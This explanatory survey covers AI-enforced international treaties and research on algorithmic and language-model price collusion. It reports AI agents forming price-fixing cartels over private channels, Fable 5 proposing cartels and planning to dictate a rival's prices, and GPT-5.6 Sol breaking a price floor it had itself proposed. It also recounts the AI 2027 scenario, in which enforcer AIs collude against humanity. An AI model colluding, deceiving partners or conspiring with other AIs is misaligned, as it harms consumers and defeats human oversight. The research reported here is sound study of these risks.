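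The article does not specify the rules for withdrawal. The agents could follow the treaty until a notice period ends and then obey the state again. If A had to give six months' notice, B would have that time to prepare, and A could not use those agents for a surprise breach. But A would be free after that, so a state that fears how strong its rival will be in ten years would want a treaty that the rival could never leave.

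### Treaties without an end

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (*AGI and Lock-in*, 2023) argue that AI could make lasting treaties between states possible. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They think that with AGI, an institution could pursue almost any set of goals for at least millions of years. One of their examples is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

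Human institutions change partly because their members die and the next generation wants something else. An AI institution could keep exact copies of its founding goals in many places and compare them to correct any errors. It could also store a complete AI mind, which could judge whether the treaty covered a weapon nobody had imagined when the parties signed. If experience gradually changed the values of the AI systems running the institution, the institution could have a fresh copy of the stored mind decide instead.

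Several copies could also vote. If five copies each have an independent 10 percent chance of having drifted, the majority will be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. As with a second AI inspector, voting fails if the copies all share a fault. Finnveden and his co-authors therefore suggest testing the systems, examining their thoughts, and shielding them from ideas that might change their values. They admit that extreme shielding would mean halting progress in philosophy.

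The institution would also have to survive its enemies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers founded it and gave it the means to defend itself. They claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely. Their claim depends on researchers learning to give AI systems the goals they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably.

The same methods would preserve a bad treaty, and *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that a stable institution with badly chosen, inflexible values could threaten humanity's whole future. A good treaty can also become outdated. Suppose two states cap the computing used to train any AI model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls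 to a third each year. If this continued for five years, a developer at the cap could match a model that had once needed 243 (3⁵) times as much computing. Enforcing the original cap would then no longer serve the treaty's purpose.

A clause allowing amendments that both states want would help. The declining state fears that its rival will change the terms alone, so the institution needs to block only the changes that one party opposes. But such a clause gives no say to people in other countries, or to later generations who might have to live under the agreement.

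### Trust while power is shifting

Some optimists hope that AI enforcement could end what political scientists call the Thucydides trap, the danger of war between a rising power and a declining one. The two states would give AI systems control of their weapons, along with firm rules for dividing power between the states. Neither could then attack the other, and both would save the cost of an arms race. They might begin with a small agreement and extend it if it worked. Leaders who already relied on AI to run their armed forces might trust its advice to accept such a deal.

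A declining state can prefer an AI-enforced treaty to war without fully trusting the AI systems to enforce it. Suppose the state would win a war with probability 0.5 today but only 0.2 next year, and that war costs each side 0.1 of the prize. Fighting now is worth 0.4 to the declining state. If it waits without protection, its rival can push its share down to 0.1. A treaty that promises it half the prize is worth 0.5 if the AI systems enforce it and 0.1 if they fail. The state prefers the treaty to war if it is at least 75 percent confident that they will enforce it. A promised share of 0.7 would lower the required confidence to 50 percent.

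The states may not have time to build even that much confidence. They would have to develop and test the enforcement system while power was shifting between them, and rapid progress in AI could speed up that shift. A state that expected to fall hopelessly behind within months might attack before the tests were finished. Either side might also sabotage the joint system, and both would have to trust the tools they used to detect sabotage.

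*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, includes conflicting views on how dangerous this period would be. Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes a rival will soon neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Karl Mueller observes that this fear could lead to an attack even if the rival could never neutralise the deterrent.

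In his chapter, Fearon doubts that AGI would let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons, because the attacker could never test its plan in real conditions and the opponent could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably. If nuclear weapons kept the declining state's share from falling below 0.3, it would need only 50 percent confidence in the enforcers to prefer the equal split to war. But it might still misjudge its own safety, as Mueller fears.

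Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that traditional arms control suits AI. Civilian and military AI are often so alike that checking one would expose secrets about the other. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce common standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, to make military systems recognisable. Companies would join to win government business and keep access to valuable markets. These rewards might make the standards easier to enforce, but they would also give members a reason to write standards that mainly kept competitors out.

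### When the enforcers agree with each other

The AI systems that negotiate and enforce a treaty might have goals of their own. In one ending of AI 2027, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a peace deal and design a joint successor to enforce it. Both governments believe the successor will uphold their treaty. But neither side's AI shares its government's goals, so the successor carries out a bargain between the two AIs, and humanity does not survive.

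The story is not evidence that this will happen. It assumes that two governments hand enormous power to systems whose goals they have failed to control. But it describes a real difficulty with asking AI systems to vouch for one another. If each government asks its own AI whether the joint enforcer is safe, both will hear "yes" whether the AIs are loyal or conspiring. The governments would learn less about the enforcer by counting missiles or measuring a data centre's power supply with simple instruments, but the results would not depend on either AI's honesty.

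Loyal AI systems could also enable collusion. If they served a country's leaders rather than its people, the leaders of two great powers could agree to divide wealth and power between themselves at their citizens' expense, and the AI systems would enforce the agreement.

### A draft treaty and the agreements of 2026

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the race to artificial superintelligence. Their draft treaty of November 2025 relies mainly on controlling chips. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². It would also restrict research that makes training much more efficient. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors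 could use cameras and measure power use and network traffic, and the chips might be built so that they could be switched off remotely.

A party that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection. The host country must open the site within 24 hours of approval, and each country can receive at most 20 such inspections a year. The coalition would first respond to a violator with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If these failed, its members could disrupt the forbidden work by other means. The draft includes a process for settling disputes, meant to prevent states from taking such steps unnecessarily.

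Each challenge inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries run their own verification efforts, with access to everything the treaty's technical body collects. Parties would also offer asylum to whistleblowers. But if China blocked an inspection, the United States would have to rely on its own intelligence and decide for itself whether to impose sanctions, leave the treaty or use force.

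Scher and colleagues accept that a state could openly break the treaty, so they try to delay any benefit from doing so. The council could limit the number of AI chips that countries make each year and would have to approve every transfer of chipmaking equipment. A state that left with few spare chips would need longer to build superintelligence, giving the others more time to respond. The state could retrain a treaty-following agent to remove its duty to refuse, but that would not give the state more capacity to make chips.

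In 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that governments lacked the political will for such a treaty, and the arrangements announced in September 2026 are much weaker. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary accord between President Trump and six technology companies. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but does not commit any other government. Gizmodo reported in October that Trump had chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

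Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to hold talks and set up a channel for AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could be useful if an AI agent attacked a foreign network without orders. The agent's government could quickly deny responsibility and offer to help stop the attack, but the other government would still have to decide whether to believe the denial.

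## Do pricing algorithms learn to collude without being told to?

Most cartels begin when managers decide to fix a price, but pricing software could produce high prices that nobody decided on. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, where over a third of the sellers had automated their pricing by 2015.

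Some pricing programs follow a rule that a person wrote, such as matching a rival's lowest price. Suppose two shops buy the same toaster for $80 and sell it for $100, and each sells five an hour, earning $100. If one shop cuts its price to $99 and takes all ten sales, it earns $190 in the next hour. The rival's software then matches the cut, and each shop goes back to five sales but earns only $95 an hour. Losing $5 an hour cancels the extra $90 after 18 hours, so a shop that expects the match has little reason to cut its price. Whether a cartel holds depends on how long it takes to discover a breach, and the software has reduced that delay to an hour.

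The shops did not need to agree on anything, but someone chose the matching rule. Other programs develop their own rules by trial and error.

### How a program learns to set a price

Most research on this question uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. In the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, it works as follows.

1. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price. A situation is the pair of prices that the two firms charged last time. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 cells.
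2. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate in the current row, but sometimes picks one at random to see what happens.
3. It observes its profit and the rival's price, which together with its own price gives the new situation.
4. It adjusts the cell it has just used and repeats the process, choosing at random less and less often.

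The adjustment in step 4 is a weighted average. In one of the paper's main settings, it is

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate in the new row).

If the old estimate was 5, the profit 0.3 and the best estimate in the new row 5.2, the new estimate is 5.036. The program has no information about its customers or its rival beyond these prices and profits, and nobody tells it to cooperate.

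### The founding experiment

Calvano and colleagues put two such programs in a simulated market. Each firm sells its own version of a product that costs 1 to make, and a price cut wins over some of the rival's customers but not all of them. The competitive price, at which each firm maximises its own current profit, is about 1.47 and earns each firm 0.223 per period. The monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, is about 1.92 and earns each firm 0.337. The paper's profit index measures how far the firms get from the first level of profit to the second:

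(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

Across 1,000 sessions of the main experiment, the index averaged 85 percent, or a profit of about 0.32 per firm. It stayed between 70 and 90 percent when the researchers varied how quickly the programs learned and how long they experimented. The table shows what happened when they changed the market.

| Market | Profit index |
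|---|---|
| Two identical firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| Two firms, one with half the other's costs | 76% |
| Two firms with 100 possible prices | 70% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | below 60% |
| Two firms that value the next period's profit at 35% of today's | 16% |

In early laboratory experiments with people, tacit collusion was common with two sellers but almost never occurred with four, although later results are more mixed. Unequal costs should also make collusion harder, because the firms have to settle how to divide the gains. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, doubted that firms could settle that division through price signals alone. The simulated firms did so fairly well, though the less efficient firm took a disproportionate share of the gain. The last row fits the theory of repeated games, in which impatient firms are harder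 to deter. Rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available price would alone have produced an index of about 12 percent.

To see what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled on their strategies, then forced one to cut its price for a single period to the level that would earn it the most in that period. The rival cut its price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. For example, a rival charging 1.78 dropped to about 1.54. In more than 95 percent of cases, the program forced to cut its price lost more in the price war than it had gained from the cut. When the forced cut was small, both programs cut further in the next period. Calvano and colleagues argue that this makes sense as punishment but would be hard to explain as a mechanical return to the old price.

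### Punishment or poor learning?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and came to a different conclusion. They reproduced the high prices and the apparent punishment, and a one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the rival cut its price just as it had after an undercut, and prices then returned to their previous level. Epivent and Lambin found the same pattern earlier. A cartel might in theory punish any departure from its agreed price, but it would be odd for it to start a price war because a member charged too much.

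In 914 of the pairs, all 225 situations eventually led back to the same price or cycle of prices. These pairs would have returned to high prices after any disturbance, so the return doesn't show that the programs were ending a punishment. Calvano and colleagues saw the same thing in 92 percent of their sessions, but took it as a sign that cooperation was robust.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired each program with an opponent that charged a high price until someone undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77 percent of the programs had undercut the opponent and permanently lost its cooperation. The researchers could write a working punishment rule by hand into a table of the same size, so the table format did not cause this failure.

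Their calculation of the gains from cheating bears most directly on whether the high prices resemble a cartel's. They worked out the most profitable plan against each partner's fixed strategy, allowing for a series of price changes instead of a single cut. The plan would have raised a program's profit by 17.5 percent on average, and by 10.4 percent in five pairs trained under rules closer to those of the 2020 experiment. The programs had almost stopped experimenting by the time prices settled, so they did not learn that cheating would be more profitable.

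Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their sessions neither program could do better against the other. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso say that test covers only single departures from a strategy, which would explain the difference. If they are right, these high prices are less stable than a cartel's, because one firm could profit by buying software that looks for longer plans. Until a firm does that, customers pay as much as they would if the punishment were real.

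Other work also traces high prices to poor learning. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices fell to the competitive level when short-sighted programs also calculated what they would have earned at other prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*, Calvano and his co-authors replied that programs that explore at random, as theirs did, still learn genuine collusion. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms can lock into high prices once they stop experimenting, and gives a minimum probability that this will happen. Identical programs can also reach high prices if they experiment in step, because when both try a high price at once, each records a good profit and neither observes what it would have earned by charging less. Hansen and colleagues obtained high prices this way from programs that could not punish each other.

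### Learning time and unfamiliar rivals

In one typical setting, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years if they set one price an hour. Prices started to rise much earlier, but den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, conclude that Q-learning finds collusive strategies too slowly to matter to a firm. They also object that the experiments commit competitors to using the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, adds that there is little evidence that firms use Q-learning much for pricing.

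Newer algorithms learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a method called soft actor-critic, in which neural networks estimate the value of every price at once. When Frick's algorithms find a price of 1.70 profitable, they also adjust their estimates for nearby prices such as 1.71, which a Q-learning program does not do. They could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, or about six years at one price an hour. In 36 percent of the tests, the rival's response made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the rest, the cut raised profit, but typically by only a few hundredths of a percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested only Q-learning and leave open whether more advanced algorithms learn real punishments.

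A firm could instead train its program in a simulation before using it, but what a program learns with one partner transfers poorly to another. When Calvano and colleagues gave their trained programs new partners, the profit index fell from 85 to about 20 percent. It recovered with further learning in less than a tenth of the original time, but that was still tens of thousands of periods. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched learning off before exchanging partners, the gap between the programs' prices and the competitive price shrank by 80 percent. In a real market where firms update their software every few months, programs like these might never settle on a high price.

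### High prices without threats

Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) sums up more than a century of American law as a ban on backroom deals, after which competition should keep prices fair. One response to learning algorithms would be to also ban programs that threaten rivals. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that prices could stay high even then.

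Their model has two sellers, and the cheaper one gets the sale. One seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns almost as much as the best single price would have earned against its rival's actual prices. This is a reasonable way to compete, and it involves no threat. The other seller picks its prices at random and ignores what the first one does.

Suppose the product costs nothing to make and the possible prices are whole dollars from $1 to $10. Ordinary competition would drive the price down to $1 or $2, and each seller would earn at most $1 per buyer on average. Now suppose the second seller picks among the ten prices at random, with equal probability. If the learning seller charges $5, it makes the whole sale when the other picks $6 or more, which happens half the time, and gets half the sale when they tie, which happens one time in ten. Its average revenue is 5 × 0.55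 = $2.75. It would earn $2.60 at $4 and $2.70 at $6, so it learns to charge $5. The random seller sells only when it picks $5 or less, and averages $1.25. Buyers pay $4 on average, at least twice the competitive price, and both sellers earn more than they would by competing.

The random seller can do better by choosing its odds carefully. Suppose prices can take any value up to $10, and the random seller never charges less than $3.68 and charges more than any higher price p with probability 3.68/p. The learning seller then earns p × 3.68/p = $3.68 on average at any price between $3.68 and just under $10. A tiny change in the odds makes a price just under $10 its best choice. The random seller undercuts that price 63 percent of the time and also earns $3.68 on average, so buyers pay $7.36 on average. This agrees with the numerical results of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, who found that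 buyers pay about 74 percent of the monopoly price when there are many possible prices.

For a stricter class of no-regret algorithms, the paper proves that neither seller could gain more than a negligible amount by switching to any other program. High prices follow whenever the second seller earns at least as much as it would by picking prices uniformly at random, even if it doesn't find the ideal odds.

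If both sellers use one of several common types of no-regret algorithm, prices fall to the competitive level. Regulators therefore couldn't judge one firm's program without knowing what its rivals use. The proof assumes that buyers purchase the same total amount at any price up to the maximum, which makes high prices more attractive than they would be in many markets. The result also holds in markets where some customers stay with the more expensive seller, as long as most customers are sensitive to price.

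### Petrol stations, online shops and trading

The best-known field study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), examined German petrol stations. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it, so the researchers looked for sudden, lasting changes typical of algorithms in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software arrived.

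Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy software when its local market was already changing. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a chain's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt, since a headquarters' decision should depend less on competition in any one local market.

If the software raised profits only by predicting demand better, margins should also have risen at stations with no local competitor. In a 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues reported that margins rose only at stations with competitors. They found in the 2020 draft that, where there were two stations, margins rose only if both adopted the software. Frick puts that rise at almost a third and notes that margins increased gradually, over about two years. This pattern is much better evidence of weaker competition than a general rise in petrol prices would be.

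The study's main weakness is that it infers adoption from prices, so a station that changed its pricing for another reason could look like an adopter. The method also assumes that headquarters changed nothing else at the same time that affected margins, such as its instructions to station managers. And two years is much less than the six that even Frick's faster algorithms would need at one price an hour, so the German programs may have learned in some other way or followed rules like the toaster shops'.

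Evidence from other markets is thinner. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites a 2022 study by Musolff that found something similar in Amazon data. In financial markets, the long learning time is less of an obstacle, because programs can interact millions of times within days or even hours. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated Q-learning traders with private information about an asset's value. Traders who compete on such information trade heavily, which moves the price towards the asset's true value and uses up their profit. The simulated traders learned to trade less heavily and so kept more of their profit.

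Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two causes of collusion among simulated trading programs. In some markets, the programs reacted to price movements that suggested someone had traded too aggressively, much as Green and Porter's cartel reacts to a low price. In markets with more random trading, the programs all learned to be too cautious in the same way, without punishing anyone. The simulation shows that both could happen, but not that trading firms' programs behave this way.

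### What the data show about intent

Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers on the German study, conclude that adoption "may have softened competition". They do not claim that the stations made an agreement, and several explanations would produce much the same margins. The owners might have made a secret deal and used the software to carry it out, each might have independently bought a program that matches price cuts, or the programs might have learned to keep prices high. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) also considers whether a shared software supplier could act as a hub through which its customers coordinate, an issue that also arises with RealPage's rent-setting software. The gradual rise in margins doesn't show which explanation is right, because Byrne and de Roos found that human petrol retailers took about as long to learn to coordinate.

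Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities demand the pricing software and test it in a replica of the market. Investigators could force a price cut and then a price rise to see whether the rival's program responds to both in the same way, and then give it an unfamiliar opponent. They could then distinguish a program that punishes undercutting from one that merely drifts back to an old price, but they could not establish why a manager chose the program or whether the manager knew that competitors had bought it too. For that, they would need the firms' messages, their contracts with the supplier, and the supplier's sales pitch.

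## Do language-model agents form cartels, and does anyone enforce them?

A Q-learning program starts with no information about markets and may need hundreds of thousands of periods to reach a high price. A language model has already been trained on textbook accounts of competition and cartels, a manager can instruct it in one sentence, and it can write to its rivals. Researchers have tested agents that see only each other's prices and agents that can also exchange messages.

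### Agents that see only prices

Fish and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), ran two GPT-4 agents for 300 periods in the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learning. They instructed each agent to maximise its long-run profit and did not mention coordination. In every period, each agent saw its recent history and two short notes it had written to itself, a plan and a list of insights. It then chose a price and updated the notes. Prices rose above the competitive level within a few dozen periods. In their plans, the agents often expressed concern about price wars, which Fish and colleagues identified as one reason prices stayed high.

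Those agents were identical, unlike many real competitors. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the agents' patience, data and number. They used DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, and set each agent's patience by changing the period over which it had to maximise profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
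| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of these results fit the theory of repeated games. A short-sighted partner is harder to deter, and a partner with poor data can't reliably detect a price cut. The difference in model size reduced collusion only slightly because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

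The figure for three agents, 36 percent, may be higher than the 22 percent for two because three agents had more room to raise prices. In the market that Calvano and colleagues used, the monopoly price is 31 percent above the competitive price with two sellers and 54 percent above it with four, because more sellers push the competitive price down. If Keppo and colleagues' market works similarly, three agents may not have colluded much more fully than two. The fall to 3 percent with five agents is harder to explain this way and suggests that collusion broke down.

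In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested markets of four sellers, using the cheapest model from each of four companies at its lowest reasoning setting. Each product costs 1 to make, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Lee ran each market 20 times, for 200 periods each time. The table uses the same profit index as the Q-learning experiments, where 0 percent is the competitive profit and 100 percent is the monopoly profit.

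| Four sellers | Profit index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| All Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| All DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| All GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
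| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

Four Claude agents charged about 44 percent more than the competitive price, whereas four agents in Keppo and colleagues' study charged only 11 percent more. The number of sellers at which collusion fails therefore seems to depend on the model and the set-up. A low profit index need not mean competition. The GPT agents' prices, for example, drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying, which hurt both sellers and customers.

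The results for mixed markets are less certain. A market with one seller of each model was clearly less collusive than the average market of identical sellers. But when Lee corrected the main test for comparing seven mixed markets, none of the differences remained statistically significant.

Lee's agents reached a high price without any visible bargaining. They also avoided the uncertainty over who should lead, which holds prices down in Harrington's model. In every run, every Gemini agent opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude agent at exactly 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods and mostly stopped moving, so markets that opened high tended to settle high. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, however, the price never fell from 3.00, which is far above what a cartel would choose.

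A cartel would also have to deter undercutting. If one seller in Lee's market cuts its price to 1.50 while the others charge the monopoly price, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 and each rival's profit falls to 0.08. If the rivals responded one period later by permanently charging the competitive price, the cut would not benefit any seller that valued the next period's profit at 54 percent or more of today's, since (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.34 − 0.08) = 0.54. But after the first 30 periods, Gemini agents cut their prices after only 22 percent of new undercuts, and Claude agents after 18 percent. When two Gemini agents shared a market with two DeepSeek agents, the DeepSeek agents charged 1.79 on average and the Gemini agents 1.85. The lower price gave the DeepSeek agents noticeably higher profits, and the Gemini agents mostly let them keep that advantage.

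### Agents that can talk

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal et al., 2025) studied agents that sold goods in a market where both buyers and sellers name prices. The sellers could chat with each other, and they coordinated. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports that monitoring the sellers and restricting their messages reduced the coordination, which suggests that the messages had helped them coordinate.

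Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) described a pricing game in which three to eight agents each paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent warned that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which customers. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

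When Anthropic then removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but that conclusion is less secure, because sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price if they competed fiercely. Anthropic's account does not give the level of the matched prices or describe what happened when an agent broke an agreed minimum. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), also reports that seller agents drifted into high prices without a channel, and that warning them not to collude often failed to stop it.

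Anthropic attributes the collusion partly to how similar the agents are. Copies of one model in similar situations tend to make the same choice, which makes it easier for them to settle on a common price. This similarity can also destroy cooperation. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk all settled on the same strategy, then all defected at the same moment and did much worse as a result.

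### Price floors in Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, has the richest examples of agents making and breaking deals. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the company's standard test, in which a single agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and its score is averaged over five runs. Agents can collude with rivals only in Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

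Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported in May that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier Claude models had. The company's next report, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), covered five Arena runs in which Claude Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 proposed every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted such invitations, while GPT-5.5 never did, although it had joined price cartels in an earlier test. Fable 5 also looked for other ways to control prices, and once planned to become a competitor's supplier so that it could dictate what the competitor charged. Fable 5 finished behind both rivals in the contest.

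Because five runs is a small sample, Andon Labs also used other business simulations outside the Arena. In those simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, so it had more opportunities to propose a deal. But after adjusting for this, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 still sent emails about coordination at more than twice the rate of Opus 4.8.

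In the July round, GPT-5.6 Sol competed against Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch, as quoted on Reece's blog (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out at a profit within days. When the others agreed, Sol immediately lowered its price to $2.14.

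Sol could raise its profit by undercutting the other agents by a penny. Suppose 90 customers always buy from the cheapest machine and split evenly when prices are equal. If all the agents charge $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and earns 30 × $0.65 = $19.50. If Sol alone charges $2.14, it sells all 90 and earns 90 × $0.64 = $57.60. Real customers would respond less sharply to a penny difference, so the actual gain was probably smaller.

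TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports final balances for this round of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) puts Opus 5 first with $11,182, but that figure is its average from the standard test. Opus 5 had no competitors in that test, so the figure isn't evidence that collusion is profitable.

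Enforcement depends on whether the other agents made Sol lose more from its penny price cut than it gained. The history of one contest isn't enough to tell, because an agent may lower its price to punish a cheat, to win back customers or to clear old stock.

### Forcing one agent to cheat

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) presents a test that separates punishment from these other reasons by comparing two copies of a market that are identical except that an agent cheats in one.

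1. The researchers let two agents trade or set prices for a while, then save the whole market, including each agent's history and notes.
2. They make a copy and give it the same random numbers for all later periods, so that both versions would continue almost identically if left alone.
3. In the copy, they force one agent to cheat for a single period, for example by cutting its price by 10 percent.
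4. They let both versions run on, and compare what the other agent does in each.
5. They add up the cheat's profits over that period and the next four to eight, and check whether cheating paid.

Suppose both agents charge 1.81, and the researchers force one to cut its price to 1.63. If the other agent charges 1.63 in the next period but 1.81 in the undisturbed version, it has matched the cut in full, and the response is 1. If it charges 1.81 in both versions, the response is 0.

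When a rival cuts its price in this market, even a firm that considers only its current profit will lower its own price by about 30 to 40% of the cut. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as punishment only if it is larger than this and cheating is unprofitable. They also ran the test on agents known to punish, to check that it would detect them.

Another check multiplied all prices by ten. Counting in dimes instead of dollars shouldn't change how far prices are from the competitive level, so an agent whose prices move closer to or further from that level is probably responding to the particular numbers in its instructions. The table gives the main conclusions for the pricing game, using a price index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. Qwen3 and gpt-oss are families of openly available language models.

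| Agent | Price index | Response to the cut | Does cheating pay? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning program | 0.73 | 1.30 | No | Punishes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | 13.12 | 0.00 | Yes | Latches on to numbers |
| Same model, trained against its own copies | 0.06 | 0.00 | Unclear | Follows a fixed habit |
| Same model, trained against a rival that copies its last price | 1.17 | 0.00 | Yes | Is deterred but does not punish |
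| Same model, trained against a cheat | 1.16 | 1.00 | No | Punishes, in 4 of 9 training runs |
| Qwen3-8B, instructions only | 1.86 | 0.09 | Yes | Latches on to numbers |
| gpt-oss-20b, instructions only | 0.13 | 0.23 | Unclear | Latches on to numbers |
| GPT-5.2, instructions only | 1.23 | 1.01 | Unclear | Punishes |

Of the nine language-model pricing agents that had instructions but no special training, only GPT-5.2 punished. But prices reached a cartel-like level in only two of its eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level.

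Tran and Yu also tested agents that trade an asset on private information, where colluding would mean trading less heavily. No agent in this setting punished others unless told to. Some appeared to collude only because they ignored how much trading the market could absorb. The same pair of Qwen3-8B agents looked highly competitive in a market with little other trading, but in a busy market they traded less heavily than a cartel would. GPT-5.5 traded at almost exactly the competitive level in both markets.

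The audit weakens one piece of evidence from the original experiment. Fish and colleagues had inferred punishment partly from the tendency of an agent's price to follow its rival's previous price. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in a gpt-oss-20b agent whose only objective was current profit, which gave it no reason to punish a rival. They did not test GPT-4 itself, so the agents in the original experiment may still have punished their rivals.

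What the agents write is also a poor guide to whether they will retaliate. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses and did retaliate, but other models mentioned them in up to 16 percent of their responses and did not. Tran and Yu let pairs of Qwen3-8B traders exchange one message per period. Most messages proposed acting together, but none contained a threat, and the agents did not respond when one of them cheated.

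### How training can produce an enforcer

Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning to train three versions of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, rewarding each for its own later profits. The pricing strategy each version learned depended on its rivals. Against copies of itself, the model learned to set its price a fixed amount above its cost, because its copies never gave it a reason to watch their prices. Against a rival that copied its last price, it learned that cutting prices was unprofitable, so it kept them high. Against a rival that repeatedly undercut it, it learned to match the cuts.

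The researchers then paired each of the last two agents with a copy of itself. Both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so their prices and profits would look the same to a competition authority. But when the researchers forced one agent to cut its price by 10 percent, that agent gained 0.39 of a period's competitive profit in the first pair and lost 0.18 in the second. The agents in the first pair had learned to keep prices high to avoid a punishment that neither would carry out.

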